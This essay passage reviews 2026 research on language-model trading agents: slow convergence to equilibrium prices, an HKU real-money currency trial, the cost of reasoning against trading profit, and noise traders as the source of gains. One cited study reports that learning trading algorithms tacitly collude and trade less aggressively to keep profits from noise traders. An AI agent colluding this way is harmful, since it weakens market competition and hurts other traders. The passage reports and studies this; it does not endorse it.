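AI agents can also miss gains from trade. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), Struski, Swistak and colleagues repeated classic experiments in which buyers and sellers post bids and offers. Markets of language models approached the equilibrium price more slowly than human markets or never reached it, and they allocated goods less efficiently. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source environment for studying such losses, in which AI agents representing customers and businesses search, negotiate and pay.

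### Profits from outside traders

An AI agent can profit in real markets without contradicting the no-trade theorem, because many people there make mistakes or trade for reasons other than private information. HKU Business School gave ten models US$100,000 each to trade for six weeks, mainly in currencies (*Testing AI in the Real World*, 2026). Returns ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek, although a later passage of the announcement names Kimi, not Qwen, as the most profitable model. Trading more often didn't reliably help. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades, while Qwen and Kimi made between 500 and 800.

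The models traded at prices set by the outside market and not with each other, so any profits came from outside traders. The differences in their returns could also be luck. A currency that typically moves 0.5% a day moves about 2.7% over 30 trading days. For a trader who borrows enough to hold three times its capital, returns would vary by about 8%. Among ten such traders with no skill, the best would finish about 25 percentage points ahead of the worst on average, which is the gap in the HKU results. *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, describes the evaluation as ongoing, and a longer run would give better evidence of skill.

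A trading profit may still be smaller than the cost of the reasoning behind it. *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that compares the two. An agent that spends $5 a day on reasoning needs a daily return of 0.05% on $10,000 to break even, but only 0.0005% on $1 million. However, Duan and colleagues find that more capital only amplifies or degrades the value of an agent's decisions. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose poor assets and GLM-4.7 timed its trades badly, and a larger account doesn't fix either problem. Here too, any profit has to come from the market outside the experiment, and some must remain there for computation to pay for itself.

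Simulated markets usually include *noise traders*, who buy and sell at random. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), language models traded with noise traders and a market maker. Prices moved closer to the asset's fair value as the models' share of the market grew. The models were correcting pricing errors that the random orders had created, and the noise traders' losses paid for those corrections.

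Noise traders are also the only source of profit for the trading algorithms in simulations by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025). Galanis summarises their finding that the algorithms, which learn by trial and error, collude with each other, reducing competition and market efficiency. The algorithms trade less aggressively than they would if they were competing, which preserves more of the profit from the noise traders.

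Language models can appear to collude when they aren't colluding. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) found that two models without reasoning barely changed their orders when the volume of random trading quadrupled, although a lone trader should then trade four times as much. They therefore seemed very competitive in a small market and more restrained than a cartel in a large one. Models with reasoning adjusted their orders almost in proportion. None of the models punished a rival for trading more than a cartel would allow unless the researchers told it to, and cartels usually depend on such punishment.

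In *The Limits of AI Trading*, Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) ask when AI traders would earn more than human traders. In their mathematical model, the humans have private signals about an asset, while the AI traders learn only from prices and their own past profits. The least sophisticated humans use their signals correctly but ignore the information in prices, much like the buyer who overbids for the company.

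Fully sophisticated humans always earn more than the AI traders because they use both signals and prices. Even the least sophisticated humans earn more than the AI traders if there is enough random trading, which makes prices too noisy to learn from. The AI traders earn more than the least sophisticated humans only if there is little random trading and the private signals are of middling quality. If the signals are very good, these humans do better by using them directly, and if the signals are very poor, prices contain little information.

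The profits again come from noise traders, whose losses equal the other traders' combined gains before costs. The AI traders all learn the same strategy and compete for the same money, so each one's profit falls towards zero as their number grows. The model gives humans better information and does not vary anyone's compute budget. Its results describe what an AI trader can learn from prices, but not what it could gain by thinking longer than another copy of itself.
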